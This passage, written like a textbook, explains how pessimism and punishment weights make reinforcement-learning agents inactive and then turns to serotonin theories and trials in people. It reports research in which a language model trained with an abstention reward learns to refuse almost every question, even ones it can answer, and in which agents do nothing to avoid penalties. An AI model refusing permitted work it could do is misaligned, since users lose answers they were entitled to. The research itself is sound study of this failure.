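The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why engineers accept underestimates of an action's value. Underestimates may slow an agent's improvement, but overestimates can draw it to actions that only seem valuable.

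Taking the lower of two estimates is the same as subtracting their standard deviation from their average. A more general rule subtracts κ (kappa) times the uncertainty, so κ is a single number that sets how pessimistic the agent is about everything. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, used one network that predicts both the value and the spread of its own learning targets, and tried five settings of κ on nine simulated control tasks. Four of them show how differently the tasks responded:

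| Task | κ = 0 | κ = 0.125 | κ = 0.25 | κ = 0.375 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| LunarLander (spacecraft in strong wind) | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

The setting of κ that nearly tripled the hopper's score ruined the lander's. The best κ was 0 in three of the nine tasks, 0.125 in four, and higher in two. Özalp also compared the agents' value estimates with the rewards they went on to collect. In tasks where a high κ hurt performance, the estimates were too low, and Özalp describes these agents as "stuck on critic underestimation", where the critic is the value network. This is pessimism in the strict sense, produced by a single coefficient. Özalp knows no better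 way to choose κ than to try several values.

Other methods are less sensitive to their pessimism coefficient. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method performs well over a broad range of values and does worse only at the extremes.

Too much pessimism does harm partly by stopping exploration. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that excessive pessimism can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose a familiar action is worth 8 with an uncertainty of 1, a less familiar one is worth 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and the agent subtracts κ times the uncertainty from each value. At κ = 0.5, the scores are 7.5 and 8, so the agent chooses the better action. At κ = 1, they are 7 and 6, so it chooses the familiar one. *Mitigating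 Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) calls this problem "pessimistic underexploration" and adds a second policy network to counter it.

Özalp's own solution is to penalise only the randomness in the learning targets. An agent is also uncertain about actions it has seldom tried, but he sees this as a reason to try them. The lander still failed at high κ, so penalising only the randomness did not prevent excessive pessimism.

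### Penalties for leaving the data

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset has a stronger reason to be pessimistic. It may overestimate an action that nobody took in the data, and it cannot try the action to find out. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, therefore adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

c × (average estimate for the actions the agent would choose − average estimate for the actions in the data)

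The coefficient c sets how strongly training pushes down the agent's own choices relative to the recorded ones. A large c keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. This is sensible if the data come from a competent driver or surgeon, but limiting if the agent could do better.

Kim and Oh (2026) report in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the method is highly sensitive to c. They changed it to learn from several consecutive recorded steps at once, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the recorded behaviour, so a smaller c is enough. On data from a moderately skilled hopping robot, the original method scored 53.0 and theirs scored 99.7. They attribute the gain largely to less pessimism, although learning from longer sequences may also help in other ways.

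The penalty can also hurt performance after the agent leaves the dataset and starts to act. Kim and Oh found that agents trained with a larger c lost more performance when they switched to an ordinary online method. A likely reason is that the penalty had pushed their estimates so low that mediocre new actions looked good by comparison. Another method, which adjusts the estimates to prevent this drop, improved much more slowly after the switch.

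*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if the penalty stays on while the agent gathers new experience. Simulated robots trained on fixed datasets, then practised without access to the old data, some with the penalty and some without it. The penalty had been useful while the robots could not check their estimates, but it became a restraint once they could. In all four tasks, the robots without the penalty finished at least as well as those that kept it.

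Removing all caution at once was not ideal either. Without the old data, performance often collapsed soon after practice began. Cho and colleagues prevented much of this collapse by temporarily holding the policy close to the one learned from the data, while keeping a small part of the original penalty. Keeping that small part steadied early practice in some tasks, but keeping more of the penalty limited final performance.

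### Learning only from the worst runs

When avoiding a rare disaster matters more than achieving a good average, engineers may train an agent to do well in its worst cases. They choose a fraction, q, and maximise the average total reward over the worst fraction q of runs. This average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as q shrinks the agent becomes more cautious.

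The standard method collects a batch of runs and improves the policy using only the worst fraction q, so at q = 0.05 it discards 95% of the runs. A run in which the agent discovers something good is usually discarded, a problem researchers call blindness to success.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested this method on a betting game in *Return Capping*. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average but usually ends in ruin. An agent trained on its worst fifth of runs should therefore bet more carefully, but it should still bet, because at these odds careful betting improves even the worst fifth. But the agent trained with the standard method ended up betting almost nothing.

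The update rule helps explain why such a policy can persist. The size of each update depends on how far a bad run falls below the boundary of the worst fifth of runs. If the agent never bets, every run ends with 16 tokens, no run falls below the boundary, and the update is zero. The agent then stops learning, although its policy is poor even by its own cautious objective.

In a maze where a guard sometimes imposed a large penalty, none of the six agents that used the standard method at q = 0.05 learned to reach the goal. Never reaching the goal was a poor way to avoid the guard, because a longer, safe route existed and agents lost a point for every step in the maze. In a lunar landing task, a stronger version of the method learned to land on the safer side but was too cautious to improve further.

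Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, found a similar failure in another maze. With 20 runs per batch and q = 0.1, the standard method learned from only two runs at a time, and early in training the worst runs were all equally bad. The method never learned a reasonable policy. Luo and Delage added a second learning signal that uses every run, and their agent quickly learned the safe route at the same q.

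Mead and colleagues also kept q unchanged. They let the agent learn from every run but capped the total reward of the best ones, so that a very lucky run counted no more than a decent one. They proved that, with the right cap, the best policy under the cap is also the best for the worst fraction q of runs. All six of their agents then learned the safe route through the maze with the guard. A low q had therefore not made the failure inevitable, since agents with the same q succeeded once they could also learn from their good runs.

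## The punishment weight: when doing nothing scores best

An agent with a high punishment weight, λ, can avoid an action even when it predicts the results correctly, because each failure counts so heavily that even frequent successes don't make up for it. This differs from pessimism, which leads an agent to avoid an action by underestimating what the action will bring.

### How sure an agent must be before it acts

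Suppose a task pays 1 if the agent succeeds, costs λ if it fails, and pays 0 if the agent leaves it alone. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worth on average:

p − λ(1 − p)

This is greater than 0 only when:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

Acting is therefore worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than λ times for every failure. Suppose the courier robot has a 70% chance of getting each parcel through a busy lobby:

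| λ | Chance of success needed | Average reward for trying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 | Deliver |
| 2 | 67% | +0.1 | Deliver |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 | Stay at the dock |
| 4 | 80% | −0.5 | Stay at the dock |

The robot stops delivering once λ passes about 2.33, which is the correct policy for its objective. If the parcels hold medicine that a failed delivery would destroy, λ = 4 may be the right weight for a failure, and the robot should leave these deliveries to someone else. But if the designer thinks a failure is only as bad as a success is good, the robot needlessly gives up an average reward of 0.4 per parcel. More experience won't change its policy, because its estimate of its success rate, 70%, is already accurate.

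Only the ratio of λ to the reward for success matters. If the reward for success is R instead of 1, the threshold becomes λ/(R + λ), so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a car that loses reward for getting close to obstacles, changing lanes, accelerating, and departing from its desired speed. If the designer puts too little weight on keeping to that speed, the car drives very slowly or doesn't move at all.

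### Penalties that depend on skill

Designers of self-driving cars have often made the opposite mistake of punishing crashes too little. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares how nine published reward functions score a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher score. The other two score the parked car higher, but even the strictest gives a parked car a lower score than a car that drives and crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

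A much heavier penalty would correct this, but it could also stop the car from learning to drive. Suppose the courier robot now succeeds half the time and could reach 95% with practice. At λ = 9, an attempt is worth −4 today and would be worth +0.5 after practice. A robot that learns only from its present results learns that staying at the dock is better, and if it stays there, it never gets that practice.

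The practice changes the robot's skill but not the threshold. For this reason, *Reward (Mis)design* suggests starting with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

### Giving up before the first success

Even a light penalty can stop a learner that has never succeeded. In Continuous Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. Reaching the flag adds 100 to the score. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the acceleration, which is at most 1, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. So even a car that accelerates fully at every step scores higher by reaching the flag before time runs out than by standing still.

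Until the agent reaches the flag, however, it has no evidence of the reward of 100. It has only been penalized for accelerating, and never for doing nothing. The agent's experience so far gives R = 0 in the formula above, so the threshold is 100% for any λ above 0. The agent learns to accelerate less, which makes it less likely to find the flag.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, measured how often this happens to DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions such as steering or acceleration. They ran two versions 1,000 times each. The version that explored by adding noise to its actions reached the flag within 50,000 steps in 22% of runs, and the version that added noise to its network's weights did so in 42%. Searches that began with random policies and ignored the reward reached the flag in fewer than 4,000 steps on average, so at this stage ignoring the reward worked better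 than learning from it.

*PC-PG* (2020) reports the same failure with PPO, which quickly learned to do nothing and never recovered. The penalty made doing nothing attractive, and the agent kept doing nothing because it explored poorly. The paper's own algorithm succeeded in every run because it gave the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. As with the agents that learned only from their worst runs, better exploration fixed the inaction without any change to the penalty.

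### A language model that stops answering

Language models often state false answers with confidence, partly because many tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. A popular remedy is the rule at the start of this section, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A model that maximized its expected score under this rule would answer whenever its chance of being right was above λ/(1 + λ), known as Chow's threshold.

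*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proved that training on this rule can instead push a model towards refusing everything, including questions it could answer well. Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at about 82%, and four-fifths of the training questions are hard. The model gets the hard questions right 25% of the time and the easy ones right 95% of the time.

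| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 |

A model that goes from answering everything to refusing everything gains 94% of the possible improvement without learning to tell easy questions from hard ones. It should then start answering the easy questions again, but by then the training signal has almost disappeared.

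To see why, let a be the probability that the model answers a given question. It depends on an internal number, v:

a = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

Training adjusts v. A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, so the reward pushes v with a force of:

a(1 − a) × m

Here m is the average score for answering that question, about −3.1 for the hard ones and +0.7 for the easy ones. Engineers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, which is meant to prevent extreme changes. It pulls v back towards its original value, v₀, with a force of:

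a(1 − a) × k(v₀ − v)

The constant k sets the strength of the pull. The collapse then takes four steps:

1. The model starts by answering nearly everything. The hard questions are more numerous and have larger losses, so they push v down.
2. The model uses the same machinery to compute v for every question, so v also falls for the easy ones.
3. As a approaches 0, a(1 − a) does too. The easy questions still push v upwards, but now only very weakly.
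4. The pull towards the original model contains the same factor, so it fades as well.

Suppose the original model answered 88% of the time. When a has fallen to 50%, the pull is 0.5k. When a has fallen to 0.01%, v is more than five times farther from its starting value than it was at 50%, but the pull is only about 0.001k.

The penalty for departing from the original model weakens as the model gets further away because the standard penalty, called KL divergence, compares the two models on what the *new* model does. A model that always refuses is compared only on refusals, which the original also produced 12% of the time, so the total penalty can't exceed about 2.1k. If the penalty compared the models on what the *original* did, it would grow without limit as answers became rarer, and the new model would keep answering at least occasionally.

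During the collapse, the average reward rises from −2.36 towards 0, and its distance from 0 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. An engineer who watched only this number would think the model was steadily improving.

### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on general-knowledge questions in about the proportions above. Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read off the exact probability of answering. They then tracked the model on 500 easy questions it had not trained on.

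In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When the experimenters forced the model to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it could still answer the questions correctly.

To test whether the shared machinery was the cause, they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median for the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of the original runs, the measured training signal from the reward was zero and the pull towards the original model was nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

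A single run with a larger model, of 7 billion parameters, ended differently, with a partial recovery. This model refused more often from the start, answering only about half of the easy questions when it had the option to refuse. It too collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, it began to answer again. The median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so many easy questions still went unanswered.

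The theory allows for such escapes, because the easy questions never entirely stop pushing v upwards, but they can take extremely long. The smaller model did not escape within 8,000 steps. In practice, the collapse may be as bad as a permanent one, since stopping the larger model's training at step 5,000 would have left a model that refused almost everything.

### When the collapse does not happen

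The theory needs three conditions, and without any one of them the collapse does not occur in the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed:

1. Answering every question must lose points on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
2. The questions must share the machinery that decides whether to answer, and its output must depend on a signal that stays within fixed limits.
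3. Refusing must be an action that the model can take during training.

λ matters in the first condition. In a simulation with an average accuracy of 55%, the learner ended up refusing every question at λ = 4.5, even though the best policy answered 47% of them. At λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, it found the best policy. The second condition rules out a simple program that stores a separate probability for each question, because in such a program hard questions have no effect on easy ones.

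These limits help explain why other researchers have trained models with this kind of rule and seen fewer false answers without runaway refusal. TruthRL and TIAR both used λ = 1, and their training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose points. Che and colleagues deliberately built a mixture of questions on which it would. They also tested only one family of models on short questions, and did not test models that refuse in their own words, as chatbots normally do.

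A model may also learn from a different λ than the one its designer chose. Many training methods have the model try each question several times, subtract the group's average score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts are refusals and one is a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −2.65 after this division, whether λ is 1 or 9. A lone right answer gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model learns as if λ were 1, so it comes to answer questions that it has only a 60% chance of getting right, even if the designer's threshold was 82%. (The language-model experiments avoided this problem by leaving out the division.)

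### Training confidence instead of refusal

Che and colleagues' repair removes the option to refuse during training. The model must answer every question and also report its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. The confidence earns a score of:

1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, this score pushes the reported confidence c towards q with a force of 2(q − c). For a model that is right 90% of the time but reports 10% confidence, the force is a strong 1.6. The force disappears only when c equals q, so the model can't lose the signal while its confidence is still wrong, as it can in total refusal.

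A model can get a perfect confidence score by always giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0, so training must also reward right answers, with a weight greater than 1.

After training, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). A small added component estimates this confidence from the model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test whether the model could state its confidence in words. With this method, the share of easy questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model reached 98% in a single run.

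This repair also makes a badly chosen λ easy to correct. The repaired version uses λ only to set the cut-off that the separate rule applies, so an engineer can change λ without retraining. In the original method, λ shapes the network's weights, and resetting it may not bring the lost answers back.

### A penalty with nothing to set against it

In the abstention experiments, right answers earned points, even if the signal from them faded. If success earns nothing, the threshold λ/(R + λ) is 100% however small the penalty, so any agent that sometimes fails does best by not trying.

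Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the "inaction trap". They wanted to train agents that make phone calls and handle customer-service requests. Such an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by calling someone who has asked not to be contacted. A computer can easily detect these violations, which makes penalizing them an appealing way to train the agent.

To test the effect of penalties alone, Li and Shi trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to prove mathematical theorems step by step. With only a penalty for invalid steps, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting no steps. When they added a reward for making progress, two of three runs still collapsed, and the third reached perfect success. Three other reward schemes without any penalty kept working in every run. Li and Shi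 warn that results at this scale varied too much for the exact numbers to mean much.

Combining the penalty with a reward for completing the task produced a very different result. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, worked on tasks that required typing commands into a real computer system, where some commands could destroy files or databases. The table shows averages over five runs.

| | Reward for the outcome only | Outcome reward and penalty |
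|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12% | 10% |

Harmful actions fell almost sixfold, and the agent did more useful work, so it wasn't avoiding harm by doing nothing. The difference in completed tasks was well within the variation between runs. But the model was too weak to complete many tasks under either scheme, so this experiment can't show whether the penalty would make a more capable agent complete fewer tasks. Li and Shi also trained agents with both signals on simpler simulated tasks, and those agents kept a high success rate while breaking almost no rules.

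An outcome reward does not always prevent the trap. Many training methods learn only from differences between several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the outcome reward is the same for all of them and has no effect, so the penalty is the only signal left. The agent is then in the same position as the car that has never reached the flag. Li and Shi therefore also reward the correct alternative to each forbidden action, and start training with a few demonstrations of good behaviour.

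What is penalised matters too. In a simulated airline's customer service, generic rules such as confirming before acting had little to do with whether the customer got the right result. Training with these rules soon led to inaction, because an agent can obey the confirmation rule by never making a risky change. Training with rules based on the airline's actual procedures, which an agent had to follow to succeed, did not lead to inaction, but on average it worked no better than training on the outcome alone.

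Li and Shi advise against penalising unproductive steps for a similar reason, since the easiest way for an agent to avoid them is to take no steps at all. This is true only if the agent can stop without a penalty.

### When waiting costs more than failing

If an agent is penalized at every step until the task ends, a heavy penalty can make it hurry instead of doing nothing. The standard example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns, with one square blocked. Two squares are exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. The robot moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to one side otherwise. It receives a small reward or penalty for each step that does not take it to an exit.

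Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, gives the best policy for five ranges of this step reward:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Never leave |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Head for the good exit and take no risk of slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer route to the good exit, with a small risk |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit, despite the risk |
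| Below −1.6284 | In most squares, head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |

When the penalty for each step is close to zero, the robot is so cautious that next to the bad exit it pushes against a wall until it happens to slip in a safe direction. When the penalty is very large, it heads straight from the starting square to the bad exit, because that exit is four moves away and the good one is five.

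The reason is clearest in the corner beside the bad exit, where a robot that never slipped could reach the bad exit in one move or the good one in four. With a penalty of 2 per step, the three extra moves would add a penalty of 6, while the good exit is worth only 2 more than the bad one. The robot takes a certain loss because every alternative is worse. Like the robot that stayed at its dock with λ = 4, it has found the best policy for a badly chosen objective.

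A moderate penalty per step can help. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared rewards for an agent walking along a line of 60 squares. It learned faster when it lost 1 for every step than when it only received 1 at the end. The penalty encouraged exploration, as subtracting a constant from every reward did for the agent that chose batch sizes. In Continuous Mountain Car, the penalty applied only to acceleration, which made standing still look best and discouraged exploration.

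The threshold formula can include both kinds of penalty. If leaving a task alone costs w, the agent should act when:

p > (λ − w)/(1 + λ)

At λ = 4, the threshold is 80% if waiting doesn't affect the score. If waiting lowers the score by 0.5, the threshold falls to 70%, and the courier robot is indifferent between waiting and attempting its deliveries through the lobby. The threshold falls to 40% if waiting lowers the score by 2. If waiting lowers it by more than 4, the robot should attempt even a delivery that is certain to fail.

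Whether a high punishment weight produces inaction or haste therefore depends on which losses it multiplies. The robot stays at its dock if the weight multiplies only failures, while the robot in the grid heads for the nearest exit if the weight multiplies only the penalty for time. If the weight multiplied every loss in the grid by 50, the penalty would be 2 for a step and 50 for the bad exit, and the robot would take the longer route to the good exit. Anyone who proposes that serotonin sets the weight of punishment would have to specify which losses the weight applies to before predicting whether an animal will freeze or flee.

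## Does serotonin act as a single parameter?

Experiments have linked serotonin to the discount factor, the learning rate, the balance between learning from good and bad outcomes, and the weight an animal gives to risk. In Doya's original scheme, serotonin set only the discount factor. Perhaps the other links are side effects, or perhaps serotonin changes several parameters at once, as Doya now suspects. But some theories hold that serotonin carries a signal, much as dopamine seems to carry the prediction error, δ, and doesn't set any parameter.

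### Signals and settings

Suppose the courier robot's estimates have settled at 9 for the dock and 10 for the corridor, so every prediction error is zero. Doubling the learning rate α changes nothing, because α only multiplies errors. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.8 produces an error of 0.8 × 10 − 9 = −1 as the robot enters the corridor, and on a longer route it would produce errors at almost every step. Briefly raising the robot's value signal in the corridor from 10 to 12, with both parameters unchanged, produces an error of 0.9 × 12 − 9 = 1.8 as the robot enters the corridor and raises only the dock's estimate.

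In an experiment, however, a value signal can be hard to distinguish from a parameter. If extra firing makes the present place seem better, a mouse will wait there longer for food even though its γ hasn't changed. Recordings of natural activity distinguish the two better than stimulation does, because a parameter should hold fairly steady through a familiar task, while a value signal should rise and fall with each cue.

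### An opponent to dopamine

Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they have much more room to speed up for good surprises than to slow down for bad ones. A second chemical that worked in the opposite direction would solve this problem.

Daw, Kakade and Dayan proposed serotonin for this role in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (2002). They speculated that brief bursts of serotonin carry prediction errors for punishment. They also gave the slow background level of serotonin a separate job, which comes from a version of reinforcement learning without a discount factor. In this version, the agent compares each reward with its long-run average reward per step, r̄:

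δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

If the robot's average reward, r̄, is 2 per step and it moves between two places of equal value, a reward of 2 produces no error and a reward of 0 produces an error of −2. Because r̄ lowers the error signal that dopamine carries, Daw and his colleagues assigned it to background serotonin. By the same logic, they assigned the average rate of punishment to background dopamine.

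Under this arrangement, serotonin bursts at each punishment but stays high when the average rate of reward is high. Boureau and Dayan (2010) abandoned it in *Opponency Revisited*. They linked background dopamine to the average rate of reward, because an animal misses more reward by being slow when that rate is high. They also cited the suggestion that background serotonin follows the average rate of punishment. If acting usually brings punishment, the animal benefits from doing nothing, so it should slow down.

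Under this revised account, background serotonin would meet all four criteria for a mood-like modulator. It would change slowly, respond to outcomes, apply across tasks and alter how vigorously the animal acts.

The evidence is less consistent with the other half of the theory, in which bursts of serotonin teach an animal about punishment. Some serotonin neurons do respond to pain, but Boureau and Dayan describe mice that lacked serotonin in the brain and learned to fear a place more strongly than normal. Lowering serotonin also seems to help animals learn to escape shocks. Animals evidently don't need serotonin to learn about danger, at least in these tasks.

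### A brake on action

Boureau and Dayan thought the original theory put too much emphasis on whether outcomes are good or bad, and too little on whether the animal has to act. Animals usually get rewards by approaching them and avoid distant dangers by keeping still. Both tendencies seem to have evolved as reflexes, so animals struggle when a task requires the opposite. In some experiments, for example, an animal loses its food if it approaches the signal that predicts it, and it has difficulty learning to hold back.

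On this view, serotonin's simplest role is to inhibit action, especially when the animal expects punishment. Boureau and Dayan cite a 2009 experiment by Crockett and colleagues in which lowering people's serotonin abolished the inhibition that punishment normally causes. They also cite work in which inescapable shocks activated rats' serotonin neurons, and the rats then became passive.

A robot with such a brake could become inactive even with accurate estimates and well-chosen parameters. Suppose the swinging door knocks the robot only when it moves through the corridor. With the knocks included, moving on is worth 6, and waiting one step before moving on is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The brake subtracts 1 from the score of any movement that might lead to a knock. This lowers the score for moving on to 5, which is less than 5.4, so the robot waits. At the next step it makes the same comparison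 and waits again. Its estimates are already correct, so further experience won't change its choice.

The brake could also explain why animals with low serotonin choose a small reward now over a larger one later. They may value the later reward normally but fail to suppress the reflex to approach the nearer one. *Serotonin and dopamine unifying affective activational and decision functions* (Cools, Nakamura and Daw, 2010) likewise attributes serotonin's apparent effects on delay and risk to one mechanism that links outcomes to action. Boureau and Dayan admit that Doya's discounting theory is hard to combine with theirs, unless different groups of serotonin neurons perform the two functions.

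Serotonin also helps to stop animals eating once they are full, when they have no punishment to expect, so describing it as a brake that responds only to punishment is too narrow. But stimulating serotonin neurons made the mice in Lottem's study work longer at a feeding site, so it doesn't seem to be a general brake on movement either.

### A code for value

Recordings from serotonin neurons have been hard to interpret because the neurons respond to good and bad events alike. In *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* (2015), Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida found that 23 neurons fired, on average, fastest after a cue for reward, more slowly after a neutral cue, and slowest after a cue for punishment, which is the pattern expected of a value signal. Yet many serotonin neurons also fire in response to punishment itself, when value should be low.

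Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2023), in *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, explain this with a known property of the cells. Serotonin neurons adapt strongly, so if their input stays the same, their firing soon drops. As a result, the firing rate reflects both the current value and how fast it is changing. In their model:

firing rate = (1 + A)v − Au

Here v is the value of the animal's situation, u is a running average of the neuron's recent activity, and A is the strength of adaptation. The firing rate can't fall below zero. The table shows a simplified neuron with A = 2, so its firing rate is 3v − 2u.

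| Moment | Value, v | Recent average, u | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting between trials | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A cue for a reward has just appeared | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The mouse has been expecting the reward for a while | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The mouse has just finished the reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A punishment has gone on for a while | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The punishment has just ended | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The neuron bursts when a reward cue appears or a punishment stops, because both events improve the animal's prospects. When a punishment is brief, the burst at its end looks like a response to the punishment itself. The model also explains why unexpected rewards produce more firing than expected ones. An expected reward has already raised the value before it arrives, whereas an unexpected one raises it all at once. Firing doesn't differ in this way for punishments, because the end of a punishment is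 an improvement whether or not the animal expected the punishment.

Harkin and colleagues tested the value model on recordings from the task in which Grossman's mice had no choices to make. Grossman had interpreted the firing in these recordings as tracking uncertainty. The value model usually predicted the firing several times better than its closest rival. The rivals included quantitative versions of the reward, surprise and uncertainty theories. If the value model is right, each of those theories describes one aspect of a value signal. The model would also explain the surprise responses on which Mainen based his argument.

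The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The theory covers what makes the neurons fire, but not the effects of their firing. McFadden reports in *uOttawa-led research team deciphering what serotonin is saying inside our brains* that the team plans to study those effects next.

A follow-up, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, examined 37 neurons one at a time, using their firing in the pauses between trials. A neuron that averages rewards over a long period is hard to distinguish from one that responds to thirst, because a mouse becomes less thirsty with every drink. The paper estimated that 48% of the neurons followed value, 42% followed thirst and 10% followed neither, but the share that followed value could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 70%.

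The neurons that tracked value averaged rewards over about 73 trials, or roughly eleven minutes, which is slow enough to resemble the running record of outcomes in theories of mood. But the mice's own expectations, judged from how much they licked before the water came, changed much faster. These expectations depended mainly on the last one to ten trials, and thirst explained nearly all of the slower changes in licking. Reviewers objected that the study used a crude measure of thirst and compared licking during the cue with firing between trials. Still, a slow record of value is a mood-like modulator only if it changes what the animal later learns or does, and the researchers found little sign that it does.

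### What 39 trials in people found

If serotonin set only one parameter, changing it should affect only the behaviours that depend on that parameter. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 serotonin studies and 68 dopamine studies in which researchers randomly assigned healthy adults to a drug, a dietary treatment or a placebo and then tested how they responded to reward or punishment. The serotonin studies included 1,491 people on a treatment and 1,523 on placebo.

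The studies used different tasks, so Mkrtchian and colleagues converted each result into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between the average scores with and without the treatment, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If people on placebo average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.32 means that treated people average 63.2. The average treated person would then score higher than about 63% of people on placebo. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

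| Effect of more serotonin on | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward processing overall | 0.02 | −0.33 to 0.36 |
| Punishment processing overall | 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Discounting of later rewards | −0.35 | −0.67 to −0.02 |
| Learning from, or sensitivity to, punishment | 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.59 |
| Aversive reflexes (six within-subject studies) | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.53 |

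Neither overall effect was clear, since both intervals include zero. The first interval is wide enough to allow for a modest effect in either direction. The negative number for discounting means that people with more serotonin were more willing to wait for a larger reward. Aversive reflexes are the automatic tendency to hold back when expecting punishment, even if acting would be better. The effect on these reflexes appeared only in within-subject studies, which tested the same people with and without the treatment. It wasn't clear when Mkrtchian and colleagues included studies that compared separate groups, but three of the within-subject studies lacked the details needed for that analysis.

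Serotonin had no clear effect on learning from rewards or on how vigorously people worked for them. Dopamine had the opposite profile, with effects of 0.26 on learning from rewards and 0.32 on vigour, but none on learning from punishment. It also reduced discounting, but only by 0.08.

### How far to trust the averages

Some of the studies raised serotonin and others lowered it. To combine them, Mkrtchian and colleagues reversed the sign of the effect in every study that lowered it. For example, if a study found that restricting tryptophan worsened learning from punishment by 0.3, they counted it as evidence that raising serotonin would improve that learning by 0.3. Most of the serotonin studies restricted tryptophan, so the table mainly shows the effects of lowering serotonin, with the signs reversed.

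This is reasonable if raising and lowering serotonin have opposite effects, but they might not. Suppose learning works best at a middle level of serotonin, and both a shortage and an excess impair it by 0.3. After the reversal, one study counts as +0.3 and the other as −0.3, so the average is zero even though serotonin affected learning in both. The drugs add another complication, since a single dose of an SSRI can lower serotonin in some parts of the brain.

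The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. This heterogeneity was substantial for both overall categories, for learning from rewards and for aversive reflexes. When Mkrtchian and colleagues removed the outlying studies, the overall effect on punishment rose to 0.32 and its interval no longer included zero. The punishment result is fragile because it depends on a few studies. The choice of tasks may explain much of the variation.

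The duration of treatment may also matter. Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, gave 32 healthy volunteers an SSRI for an average of 26 days and 32 others a placebo. The drug group had a lower learning rate for punishment on trials where people could lose money, the reverse of the pooled result. The evidence was weak, because the difference was credible at the 90% level but not at 95%, and the groups performed equally well. In an earlier study, a week on an SSRI had increased learning from punishment. Langley and colleagues suspect that the brain needs about three weeks to adapt to the drug. If so, experiments with a single dose or diet may reveal little about people who take an antidepressant for months.

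### Which theory do the trials favour?

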